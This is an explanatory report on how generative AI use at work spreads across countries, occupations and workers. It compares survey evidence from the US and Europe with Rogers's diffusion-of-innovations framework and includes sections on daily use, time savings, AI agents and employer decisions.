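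Bick and colleagues used the same questionnaire to survey workers in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They surveyed about 5,000 people in each country in May and June 2025, and about 3,000 in each in January and February 2026. Respondents were aged 18 to 67 (63 in France) and had worked in the previous week. A commercial firm recruited them from its online panel, and Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's workforce by characteristics such as age and education.

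In early 2026, three years after ChatGPT's launch, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. The average in the six European countries was 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. All seven countries had passed the 16% line, but the American share was 68% higher than the Italian one.

The gap is wider when measured in time. Bick and colleagues asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long each day. They estimated that American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using it, roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

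The gap between the United States and the three lowest countries, Germany, France and Italy, also widened between the two waves. The American share rose by 3.6 points, while theirs rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The samples are too small to distinguish growth of 0.1 points from growth of one or two points, so use in those three countries may have grown slowly rather than not at all.

European firms followed a similar pattern over a longer period. In the European Union's yearly survey of firms with at least ten employees, the share using some kind of AI rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. Countries kept nearly the same order from year to year, and the early leaders gained most. The standard deviation of the national shares rose from 4.9 to 10 percentage points.

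Countries that are behind may still reach the same level as the leaders, even if the gap is widening. When two groups follow the same S-curve a couple of years apart, the gap between them widens while the leader is on the steep part, as it did for the programmers and nurses in the earlier example, and closes later. Italy's 26% in early 2026 is below every American figure since August 2024, so Italy would be at least a year and a half behind if it is on the same path. Two waves are too few to show whether it is.

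### Jobs, firms and the gap between Europe and the United States

A more modest version of the timing reading would be that similar workers in similar firms reach the same share of AI users at the same time. Italy would then be behind because fewer Italians have jobs in which AI is useful.

Bick and colleagues used a standard method that divides a gap between two groups into a part due to their make-up and a remainder. Suppose 60% of workers in one country have desk jobs, and 60% of its desk workers and 20% of its other workers use AI, so its overall share is 44%. In a second country, 40% have desk jobs, and 50% of the desk workers and 15% of the others use AI, which gives 29%. If the second country kept its mix of jobs but its workers used AI at the first country's rates, its share would be 36%. The mix of jobs therefore accounts for 8 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 7 points come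 from different rates of AI use among workers with similar jobs.

The calculation used education, age, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size, all of which matter in similar ways across the seven countries. On average, use was 25 percentage points higher among workers with a university degree than among those without one, and 14 points higher among workers aged 45 or under than among older ones. In every country, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations used AI, compared with fewer than 27% in personal services. In the United States, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten.

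Over both waves, the average gap in AI use between the United States and the European countries was 10.9 points. Differences in workforce make-up accounted for 6.1 points (55%), with occupation, industry and workplace size contributing about twice as much as education, age and sex. Adjusting for these differences eliminated Sweden's gap, so a Swedish workforce with American jobs and firms would probably use AI about as much as the American one does. The same adjustment widened the United Kingdom's gap, because its mix of jobs and firms already favours AI more than the American mix.

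The modest version of the timing interpretation therefore holds for Sweden but leaves almost half the average gap unexplained. Bick and colleagues then added to the calculation whether a worker's employer encouraged AI use. Together with the other characteristics, encouragement accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries and 67% in the United Kingdom. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap.

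Bick and colleagues caution that the association in these figures does not establish a cause. Employers probably encourage AI most where it is most useful. Workers who already use it may also be more likely to notice management's messages about it and to call them encouragement. Even so, the result gives less reason to attribute differences between countries to workers' temperament. Americans may have tried AI sooner partly because more of their employers encouraged them to.

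### An early picture of 35 countries

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) covers many more countries at an earlier date. It uses the European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers visited about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in the 27 EU countries and eight others. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" and named ChatGPT and similar tools as examples.

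Overall, 12% said yes. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about 25% in Luxembourg, and was generally higher in northern and western Europe than in the south and east. Henseke expects the levels to have changed a lot since then. The spread is still good evidence against the timing reading, because everyone answered the same question about the same length of time after the launch, yet Luxembourg's share was more than eight times that of Bosnia and Herzegovina.

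Occupation mattered most for AI use. Henseke gave each occupation an exposure score, the share of its jobs in which AI could substantially speed up tasks. In the fifth of the workforce with the lowest scores, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the fifth with the highest. Education, computer use and industry accounted for part of this difference. After he controlled for them, a rise of one standard deviation in exposure still went with a rise of about 5 percentage points in use, down from 10.

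Henseke then compared workers in the same occupation to find out which of those exposed to generative AI used it. Three characteristics still made a clear difference when he considered all the characteristics together: a university-level qualification, work that involves solving problems and learning new things, and a say in how the organisation runs. For example, graduates' lead over non-graduates was 2.7 points larger in an occupation one standard deviation above the average for exposure than in an average occupation. Recent training, freedom to choose the order and pace of one's work, and a workplace of more than 100 people each seemed to help when he looked at them separately, but none clearly did once he took the others into account. Repetitive work made no clear difference either way.

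In 2024, 13.8% of men and 9.7% of women used AI at work, and most of the difference was in the occupations most exposed to AI. The average gap was also about 4 points in the later surveys by Bick and colleagues, but by then about a third of workers used AI. Men were therefore only about an eighth more likely than women to use it, compared with about 40% more likely in 2024. The two studies cover different countries, but if the change is real, some of the women who looked like late adopters in 2024 were only a year or so behind.

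Exposure to generative AI turned into use most readily in countries where many people already worked at a computer nearly all day (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, it did so more readily where more workers received training and where the average job demanded more abstract thinking. National productivity made almost no further difference. Henseke compared only 35 countries, so these patterns are suggestive. They resemble the earlier gap in office computer use between white-collar and blue-collar workers.

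### Employers' role in the two studies

Bick and colleagues regard employer encouragement as the best predictor of who uses AI. Henseke contrasts this with his own evidence, which points to workers' skills, the content of their jobs and their influence over decisions. He thinks his results fit a German study that found much of the spread of AI was informal and led by workers.

Henseke and Bick and colleagues disagree partly because they measured different things. Henseke had no measure of whether employers encouraged AI, so he could not have found that it mattered. He was also explaining why some people in exposed occupations use AI and others do not, whereas Bick and colleagues were mainly explaining why countries differ. In Henseke's data, having a say in decisions helped explain differences in AI use within a country but not between countries.

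The two studies may also disagree because of their dates. In early 2024 many employers had no policy on AI, and workers could open a chatbot in their browsers. By 2026 more employers had bought licences and told their staff to use the tools. Workers could have led adoption at first and employers later, so both studies could be right about their own period.

Bick and colleagues asked a more direct question than Henseke did, but workers' answers may partly reflect their own use of AI. Henseke's questions about influence at work do not mention AI, so enthusiasm for AI is less likely to affect the answers. However, workers with influence may also have better jobs in ways that he could not observe.

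In these studies, workers use AI most in the industries and countries where firms use it most. Henseke reports a correlation of 0.86 between worker and firm use across 303 combinations of industry and country. He points out that this correlation cannot show whether firms' investments led workers to use AI or the reverse. Evidence on what happens when an employer changes its policy would help settle this.

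### Why surveys give such different figures

The European Central Bank has higher figures than either study, from its Consumer Expectations Survey of about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) gives the share of workers using AI on the job as 26% in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a narrower count from the same survey, which the bank published in November 2026: 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily. Most of the difference between 52% and 44% is probably people who use AI less than once a week.

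The Bank of Korea estimated that 51.8% of South Korean workers used generative AI for their work in 2025, when the American series was still below 41%. Some of that difference may come from the method, since the Bank of Korea ran its own survey with its own sample.

The European estimates show how far apart such surveys can be.

| Who was covered | Date | What counted as use | Share | Reported by |
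|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in 35 countries | 2024 | AI that simplifies mental tasks or makes recommendations | 12% | Henseke |
| Workers in the euro area | 2024 | AI on the job | 26% | Cyprus Mail |
| Workers in the EU | 2024–25 | "AI-powered tools" for work at least once in 12 months | 30% | Henseke |
| All Europeans aged 16 to 74 | 2025 | Generative AI for work in the past three months | 15% | Henseke |
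| Workers in six countries | Early 2026 | Generative AI for the job | 32% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers in the euro area | 2026 | AI on the job | 52% | Cyprus Mail |
| Workers in the euro area | 2026 | AI at least weekly | 44% | Business Quarter |

Some of the differences come from definitions. "AI-powered tools" may include a translation program or a scheduling system that nobody would call generative AI. Asking about a whole year also gives a larger share than asking about a week. The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026) reports Gallup's figure of 50% of American workers in early 2026, which includes people who use AI only a few times a year. Unlike the other figures in the table, the 15% is a share of everyone aged 16 to 74, including pupils and pensioners. Few surveys count people who use AI without noticing, for example when they read the summaries at the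 top of search results.

How researchers find respondents may matter as much. For 2024, the European Central Bank's figure is about twice Henseke's. The difference in countries covered does not seem to be the main reason, since Henseke's share was still only 13.8% when he counted only employees of private firms in the European Union with ten or more staff. His interviewers visited a random sample, whereas many other surveys use panels of people who signed up online. Panel members may be more at ease with software than the average worker, and weighting by age and education does not fully correct for that.

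The bank's survey may have the same problem. The Greek news site iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reports that respondents expected 46% of the workers in their industry to be using AI in five years, up from 34% a year earlier. Yet 44% of the employed respondents already used it every week. Either people underestimate how much their colleagues use AI, or the respondents use it more than their colleagues do.

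The same survey question can produce different estimates on different panels. In May 2025 the Real-Time Population Survey put AI use among American workers at 35%. At about the same time, Bick and colleagues asked the same question in the United States through another firm's panel, and their figures imply about 39%. By early 2026 both surveys put it at 43%. Measured use therefore rose 8 points on one panel and less than 4 on the other, so two waves are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

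Differences of this size can reverse the order of countries. According to the Ukrainian news report *Використання штучного інтелекту європейськими працівниками не меньше ніж в США* (Сизов, 2026), European Central Bank economists considered weekly use in the euro area comparable to that in the United States. The writer Dror Poleg's tracker of the Real-Time Population Survey seems to support them, showing that nearly four in ten American workers had used generative AI in the past week in the second quarter of 2026, slightly below the bank's 44%. *Mind the Gap*, however, found Americans 11 points ahead. Its comparison is more trustworthy because the same researchers asked the same question in every country in the same weeks.

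Surveys of firms differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares the US Census Bureau's estimate that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of workers who did. A survey of senior executives, cited by Bick and colleagues, found 78%. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, whatever its size, while the executives' figure gives more weight to larger employers. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau also asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production.

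Whether an industry appears to have passed 16% therefore depends largely on which survey is used. Comparisons within one survey are much more reliable, and they all show large differences between workforces at the same date.

### Widespread but shallow

Industry averages don't show whether people with the same job adopt at the same time. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, using four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey from August 2025 to May 2026, covering nearly 14,000 workers. They recorded each person's occupation and looked up its ten most important tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Respondents then marked the tasks they performed and those for which they regularly used generative AI.

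Nearly 80% of software developers and 87% of computer and information research scientists used generative AI for some part of their work, compared with 5% of animal caretakers, 8% of receptionists and 10% of licensed practical nurses. The task with the highest share of use was reading documents to gather technical information, at 61%. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or to collect biological specimens from patients.

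Bick and colleagues call AI use at work "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only about 16% of occupations. Around 40% of tasks had more than 20% of workers using AI for them, fewer than 3% had more than 50%, and none reached 70%. In high-use occupations, most workers use AI for something, but they use it for different parts of the job.

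Occupations' shares of early users are spread fairly evenly between 10% and 80%, and fewer than a fifth of occupations fall between 10% and 20%, the range that contains Rogers's 16%. These figures give no evidence of a group of about one in six, and assuming the same share in every occupation would be wrong for most of the workforce.

The potential usefulness of AI only partly predicts where people use it. The best of six published scores of occupations' exposure to AI accounts for about half of the variation in use between occupations. Another of the scores predicts that 54% of receptionists and 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but only 8% and 17% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential records, fixed procedures and limited computer skills limit use in these jobs. Among special education teachers, 71% use AI, compared with a predicted 39%. Some of these gaps may be due to chance,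 because the analysis includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents.

AI use also varies widely within occupations. In about 40% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI and at least half do not. Detailed occupation accounts for less than 18% of the variation in who uses AI.

### What the spread leaves for thresholds and disposition

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* describes adoption with a threshold model much like the programmers and nurses example. A worker uses AI for a task when the productivity gain exceeds her cost of adopting it. Part of that cost depends on the task, for example if it involves confidential records. Another part depends on the worker and is the same across her tasks. The rest is specific to that worker on that task, since one person may find AI easy to use for code and awkward for brainstorming, while a colleague finds the reverse.

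A disposition to adopt early would show up in the part of the variation in AI use that depends on the worker. To estimate the size of that part, Bick and colleagues analysed about 55,600 worker-task combinations.

| What the analysis takes into account | Variation in AI use explained |
|---|---|
| The task | 11% |
| The task, plus age, sex, race and education | 13% |
| The task, plus which individual is doing it | 44% |

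Some people therefore use AI for much of their work, while others who do the same tasks use it for little or nothing. Age, sex, race and education explain hardly any of this difference. This is the best evidence so far that AI use depends on the person as well as the job, and it may support the view that early adoption is a personal trait.

But the worker's part of the cost includes more than temperament. It includes her skills, her beliefs about AI and her experience with it. It also includes her workplace, because an employer who encourages or forbids AI usually does so for most of her tasks at once. In *Mind the Gap*, age, education, occupation, industry and workplace size together explained 16% to 19% of the variation in who used AI in each country. Adding employer encouragement raised the figure to between 42% and 47%. The two analyses explain different things, so one result can't be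 subtracted from the other, but a large part of what looks like a difference between people could be a difference between their employers.

Experience could also create lasting differences between people who began with the same temperament. Learning to write a good prompt and spot a wrong answer takes time, but a worker who has learned this on one task can apply it to the next. Bick and colleagues looked for this effect in three ways.

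Among workers who used AI, those who had been using it six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. This difference is modest, since the average worker performs 4.7 tasks, and it may arise because people who start sooner are keener to use AI.

Bick and colleagues next tried to separate the effect of experience with AI from that of keenness to use it. For each worker, they calculated how commonly other people used AI for the rest of her tasks. More than half of people use AI to analyse data, for example, while nobody uses it to inspect electrical equipment. If experience carries over between tasks, someone who writes reports and analyses data should be more likely to use AI for her reports than someone who writes reports and inspects electrical equipment. They found this pattern, with a rise of 10 percentage points in the use of AI for a worker's other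 tasks going with a rise of 5 to 7 points for the task in question.

Using the same approach, Bick and colleagues found that people whose tasks made them likely to use AI at work were also more likely to use it outside work, which fits the idea that they had brought the skill home from work.

Both comparisons assume that people keen on AI do not choose jobs with tasks that suit it. This may not hold, because Bick and colleagues could control only for broad groups of occupations. Within narrower groups, people's tasks were too similar for the method to work. Still, all three results suggest that some of the gap between colleagues comes from an early advantage that grew. One of two equally curious clerks could end up far ahead of the other because the first happened to have a task that AI did well in 2024.

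Thresholds account for much of the difference between occupations, since use is high where AI helps with the work and low where it does not. Disposition, along with skills, experience and employers, may account for some of the difference between people in the same occupation, but no study here measured disposition directly. These comparisons also cover only one technology, so they cannot show whether the same people were first to adopt earlier tools.

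## Daily and heavy users of AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, the polling company's running summary of its workplace surveys, reports that 16% of American employees used AI in their jobs every day in August 2026. Rogers's innovators and early adopters also add up to 16%, so a manager might mistake daily users for those two groups. They are different measures, because Rogers sorted people by when they began using something new, whereas daily users are defined by how often they use a tool that many of their colleagues also use now and then.

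Rogers's scheme treats each person as having adopted or not. That worked well enough for hybrid corn in Iowa, where farmers who adopted it went on to plant it on nearly all their corn land. AI users differ much more in how much they use it. In May 2026, 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate from the same survey that this use took up only 6.3% of all working hours. If users work as many hours as everyone else, that is about 14% of their working time, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. This average combines people who ask for help with one letter a month and people who use AI all day.

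### Gallup's figures by frequency of use

Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. It recruits its panel by random sampling, and recent waves have covered more than 22,000 people. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* gives the results up to the second quarter of 2025, and Andy Kemp has written up most of the later waves. The last column below shows daily users as a share of all users.

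| Survey wave | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily | Daily users as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2023 | 21% | 11% | – | – |
| Second quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% | 20% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 22% |
| November 2025 | 46% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% | 26% |
| May 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% | 29% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 30% |

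Daily use was 4% in the second quarter of 2024. It rose by one or two points in every wave between the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026, doubling to 16%. That figure will probably be out of date within a quarter or two. At least three-quarters of the people who used AI daily in August 2026 had not done so two years earlier, so most of them became heavy users fairly recently, whenever they first tried AI.

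The share of workers using AI almost stopped growing in late 2025. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* had reported a jump from 40% to 45% in August, but the figure in the next wave was 46%. O'Brien and Sanders (2026), in *Meet a 70-year-old Home Depot store associate who uses AI*, give a margin of error of one point for that wave and mention signs that adoption might be reaching a plateau. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* called total use flat but reported that daily use had risen by two points and use at least a few times a week by three. Existing users were using AI more often, while few people were starting.

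Total use then rose from 46% to 50% by February 2026, ending the plateau, according to Kemp in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Anyone who had calculated Rogers's groups with 46% as the ceiling would have been wrong three months later.

### Industries and roles

The daily share also differs a great deal between sectors. Kemp's figures for November 2025 give the fullest picture.

| Group of employees | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
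|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 57% | 31% |
| Professional services | 62% | 36% | 16% |
| Retail | 33% | 19% | 10% |
| Jobs that people could do remotely | 66% | 40% | 19% |
| Other jobs | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Leaders | 69% | 44% | – |
| Managers | 55% | 30% | – |
| Employees who manage nobody | 40% | 23% | – |

In that wave, 16% of workers in professional services used AI daily. By August 2026 the share was 24%, compared with 29% in finance and 44% in technology, according to Gallup, while the other seven industries ranged from 8% to 17%. Technology's lead over the national average grew from 19 points to 28 in nine months. In late 2025, total use in technology rose only from 76% to 77%, but the share using AI at least a few times a week rose from 50% to 57%. Most people in the industry who were going to try AI had probably done so by then, and the remaining differences were in how much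 they used it.

The gap in frequent AI use between leaders and employees who don't manage anyone has also widened. In 2023, 17% of leaders and 9% of these employees used AI at least a few times a week. By November 2025, the shares were 44% and 23%. Kemp attributes part of the gap to leaders being more likely to have office jobs in which AI is easy to apply.

Few retail workers use AI, but those who do are about as likely to use it daily as users in professional services (30% and 26%). O'Brien and Sanders describe Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot store in Florida. About once an hour, he asks an AI assistant on his own phone about supplies he does not know well. He had joined the store the year before, after decades in the car business, and his employer had neither told him to use AI nor stopped him. A new job with thousands of unfamiliar products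 is enough to explain why he uses it so often, whatever his general taste for new things.

### Daily use in other surveys

Several surveys from 2026 put daily use close to one worker in six. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 55% of American workers in March had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks, and that 24% of those, or 13% of all workers, had used it every day in the previous week. Gallup's figure for February was also 13%. The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026) reports that about a third of Irish workers use AI and almost half of those use it daily, or roughly 16% of the workforce. The European Central Bank's figure for the euro area was about 18%.

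These results do not establish a constant share, because they come from countries at different stages of rising AI use and from questions with different wording. Bick and Blandin found in 2024 that 9% of American workers used generative AI every working day, about twice Gallup's 4% for the second quarter of that year. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that, among government workers who use generative AI, between 20% and 35% use it daily in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States, compared with half in South Africa.

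Asking how often people use AI also shows differences that a yes-or-no question misses. The gap between the shares of men and women who use AI at work had shrunk in relative terms by 2026, but the Census Bureau found that 30% of male users had used it every day in the previous week, compared with 17% of female users.

### Who saves the most time

A daily user might ask only one short question each morning, so researchers have also asked how much time AI saves. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 American workers between June and August 2026 for Northeastern University. They counted as users the 45% who used AI for work at least once a month, but not the 10% who had tried it only once or twice.

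Of all workers, 33% reported that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. When Lazer and colleagues valued each hour by household income, the savings were even more concentrated, with 10% of workers accounting for 68% of the total value.

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 9 save ten hours a week each, 24 save three hours each, and the rest save none. The 9 heavy savers account for 90 of the 162 hours saved, or 56%, but they need not be a separate kind of person. Whenever a few people have much more of something than most, they have a large share of the total, and the size of the group depends on where the researcher draws the line. If the line were one hour a week, the group would be 33% of workers instead of 9%.

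| Group of workers | Share who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school only | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
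| Women | 27% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 39% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 28% |

Time savings also rose steeply with seniority. Workers under 25 were the least likely of the three age groups to save time, contrary to the common idea that the youngest workers lead. Their jobs may give them fewer uses for AI or less freedom to decide how they work.

Much of the gap in time saved between education levels comes from whether people use AI at all. Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use it at least monthly, compared with 30% of those who finished only high school. About 80% of the graduate-degree users and about 67% of the high school users save at least an hour a week. If high school graduates were as likely to use AI as people with graduate degrees, but those who used it were no more likely to save time than they are now, 49% of all high school graduates would save an hour a week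 instead of 20%. That would close about three-quarters of the gap. Jones (2026) similarly found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already.

These results have two weaknesses. Lazer and colleagues used a non-random online sample, which, like other online panels, may include too many people who are at ease with software, even after weighting. Respondents also had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which is hard to judge and easy for someone who likes the tool to exaggerate.

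The Census Bureau's figures suggest that the Northeastern estimates are too high. The Bureau asked people who had used AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it, and 15% answered more than four. That is about 6% of all workers, whereas Lazer and colleagues found that 9% saved at least eight hours. The survey that Nordqvist describes estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours. The Northeastern figures imply a saving of at least 2.4% of a 40-hour week, assuming that everyone in the top group saved exactly eight hours and everyone else who saved time saved exactly one. With the more realistic averages in the example, the saving is about 4%.

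The concentration of time savings seems real, because it also appears in the Census data. If the 6% of workers who saved more than four hours saved seven on average, and the others saved the midpoint of the range they chose, that 6% would account for about half of the hours saved. The surveys agree that a small minority gets most of the benefit, but they differ on its size.

### Re-invention

Heavy users often do different things with AI, as well as doing more. In the third edition of his book, Rogers used the term re-invention for the degree to which users change an innovation as they adopt it. Until the mid-1970s, diffusion researchers assumed that adopters simply copied what others had done, and dismissed reports to the contrary as noise. When they began to look for re-invention, they found a good deal of it. In a national survey of American schools that had adopted new teaching programmes,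 56% had put only selected parts into practice. Californian mental health agencies had changed 55 of the 104 innovations they had adopted.

Rogers thought re-invention was most likely when an innovation was a general tool with many uses, such as the computer. People also re-invent an innovation more when its parts are independent and can be used separately. AI chatbots fit both descriptions. A lawyer can use one to summarise contracts but never to draft letters, and her secretary can do the reverse. Rogers warned that the rate of adoption becomes ambiguous when users change an innovation a lot, since two people who count as adopters of the same thing may be using it quite differently.

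Open University course material reports the criticism that Rogers reduced diffusion to a choice between adopting and not adopting, and discussed re-invention only briefly. The criticism is fair to the extent that his five groups leave out how much people use an innovation once they have it, which varied in one of his own examples. In 1980 the US Department of Agriculture gave 200 Kentucky farmers free boxes that displayed weather and market reports on their television sets. Cost could not keep anyone from adopting, but farmers with larger farms used the service somewhat more because information was worth more to them.

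*Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) compares Gallup respondents who used AI at least a few times a week with those who used it less often. The frequent users were nearly three times as likely to use it for coding (22% against 8%) and for automating processes (21% against 8%). The share of users who thought AI had made them more productive rose from 45% among those who used it for one or two purposes to 90% among those who used it for seven or more. Kemp notes that this does not prove that using AI for more purposes raises productivity, since people who find AI valuable look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more of them.

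But most people have not changed their work much. In organisations that had introduced AI, only 14% of employees strongly agreed in May 2026 that it had transformed how work gets done. Kemp (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in how much they collaborated or in mental effort.

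### AI agents and a possible new curve

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, by using other software on the user's behalf. If adopting an agent is a separate decision from adopting a chatbot, with its own costs and risks, workers may be starting a second adoption curve while the first is still rising. Someone who used a chatbot daily in 2025 could be in the late majority for agents.

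The most detailed evidence comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the use of Codex, an agent that OpenAI released for programmers in April 2025 and later extended to other work. Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. In June, 17.3% of active users with business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts and almost all of OpenAI's staff.

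The 17.3% is a share of people who already used ChatGPT or Codex, so it can't be compared directly with Rogers's first 16%. In a company where 60% of the staff used either tool, it would be about 10% of the staff. It is also unknown how many people will eventually use agents, so these users may not be early adopters in Rogers's sense.

The order of adoption is similar to that for chatbots, with engineers first and lawyers well behind. In business accounts, the average engineer produced 27% of their AI output through Codex, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which models write), compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker. But Codex produced 17.6% of legal workers' combined AI output, because the few who used it used it heavily. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT use was spread widely across jobs within firms but varied greatly in intensity.

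Late starters can catch up quickly, although southern farmers took up hybrid corn later and more slowly than Iowans. At OpenAI, engineers already used Codex for more than half of their AI output in January 2026, when legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of those departments' AI output reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI is not a typical employer, since its staff know the models well, have no limits on their use and were receiving training in Codex at the time.

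One could also argue that agents are not a separate innovation. ChatGPT can already browse the web and run code, and 22% of its exchanges in one week of June 2026 used some outside tool, compared with 60% of those in Codex. Someone can go from asking questions to handing over tasks without deciding to adopt anything new. The product also changes while people are using it. By OpenAI's automated estimate, the share of Codex users with personal accounts who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This is closer to re-invention, with the makers changing the tool while users change what they do with it.

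Evidence on the wider workforce is thinner. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, drawn at random from a panel. One in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The question did not mention agents, and a chatbot could do some of these tasks. AI usually helped with only part of a task, and even among people who design software, only 10% had it do all or nearly all of that work. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology professionals found a sharp rise in the use of agents at work over the previous year, though most of their organisations still limited what the agents could do unsupervised.

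Agents also make frequency a poorer measure of heavy use. On one day in June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for two and a half hours. The top 1% recently averaged at least 71 hours a day by running several agents at once. They would all fall in the same group on Gallup's question as someone who asks a chatbot one question every morning. Johnston and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to measure how much work people hand over and how long the agents run, as well as how many people use them.

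## How employers' decisions affect who uses AI

OpenAI puts no limit on its staff's use of Codex, but most workers first need a manager to buy licences, allow the tool to be used with company data or set aside time for training. The five adopter groups don't account for these decisions because they come from studies of people who chose for themselves, such as Iowa farmers, who needed nobody's permission to plant hybrid corn.

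### Four kinds of decision

Rogers called a choice like the farmer's an optional decision. In a collective decision, the members of a group reach a consensus that binds them all, as when voters in some Californian cities and counties required solar water heating in every new home. In an authority decision, a few people with power or expertise decide for everyone else. Rogers's example was the president of an American electronics company who decided that all his male employees should wear white shirts and dark suits. A contingent decision becomes possible only after an earlier one, as when a professor could not choose to use a word processor until the head of department had bought the equipment.

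Rogers acknowledged that early diffusion researchers studied optional decisions almost exclusively, although collective and authority decisions are probably much more common in factories, schools and government offices. He thought that authority decisions generally lead to the fastest adoption if the people in charge are open to new things, but that staff often find ways to avoid following them.

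The use of AI at work involves several of these kinds of decision. A clerk who opens a free chatbot in her browser is making an optional decision. Her decision to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, is contingent because her employer has to buy her a licence first.

Contingent decisions, which employees can make only after their employer has adopted a tool, can make keen people look like late adopters. Suppose two insurance companies each have 100 staff, and everyone starts using a new AI assistant within a year of getting access. If the second company buys the assistant a year after the first, its keenest employee is the 101st of the 200 people to adopt it. Rogers's method puts her in the late majority, even if she started on the first day she could.

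### How an organisation adopts something new

Rogers divided adoption inside an organisation into five stages, with the decision to adopt coming after the second. In agenda-setting, people identify a problem or come across a new tool that might solve one. In matching, they judge how well the tool fits the problem. If they go ahead, they adapt the tool and the organisation to each other (redefining and restructuring), staff work out what it means for their own jobs (clarifying), and it becomes an ordinary part of the work (routinising). Rogers thought that organisations more often start from a solution than from a problem, as a company does when it buys chatbot licences and then asks its departments to suggest uses.

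The conditions that help an organisation come up with new ideas can make it harder to put them into practice. According to Rogers, organisations in which a few leaders hold most of the power consider fewer new ideas, but may find it easier to put one into practice once the leaders have chosen it. Organisations with many highly trained specialists propose many ideas but struggle to agree on any of them.

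One of Rogers's cases shows that a decision to adopt may not last. In the 1960s the principal of an American school, which Rogers called Troy, quickly introduced computer scheduling, which gave students more free time. Thirteen teachers opposed it from the start. Many other people did not understand it and blamed it for vandalism and falling test scores. The opposition grew until the school board voted to drop the system. A researcher who looked only at the principal's decision would have recorded a successful adoption, and the principal did gain a national reputation as an innovator.

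### Encouragement in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's national statistics office to survey about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026). They chose eleven occupations in which AI chatbots can save time, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development. About 43% of these workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, 21% had employers who allowed it, and 6% had employers who prohibited it.

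The table compares workers in the same occupation who were similar in age, sex and experience. An enterprise chatbot is one that the employer provides.

| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot for work | Used one daily |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three below | 41% | 7% |
| Provided an enterprise chatbot | 57% | – |
| Provided training | 69% | – |
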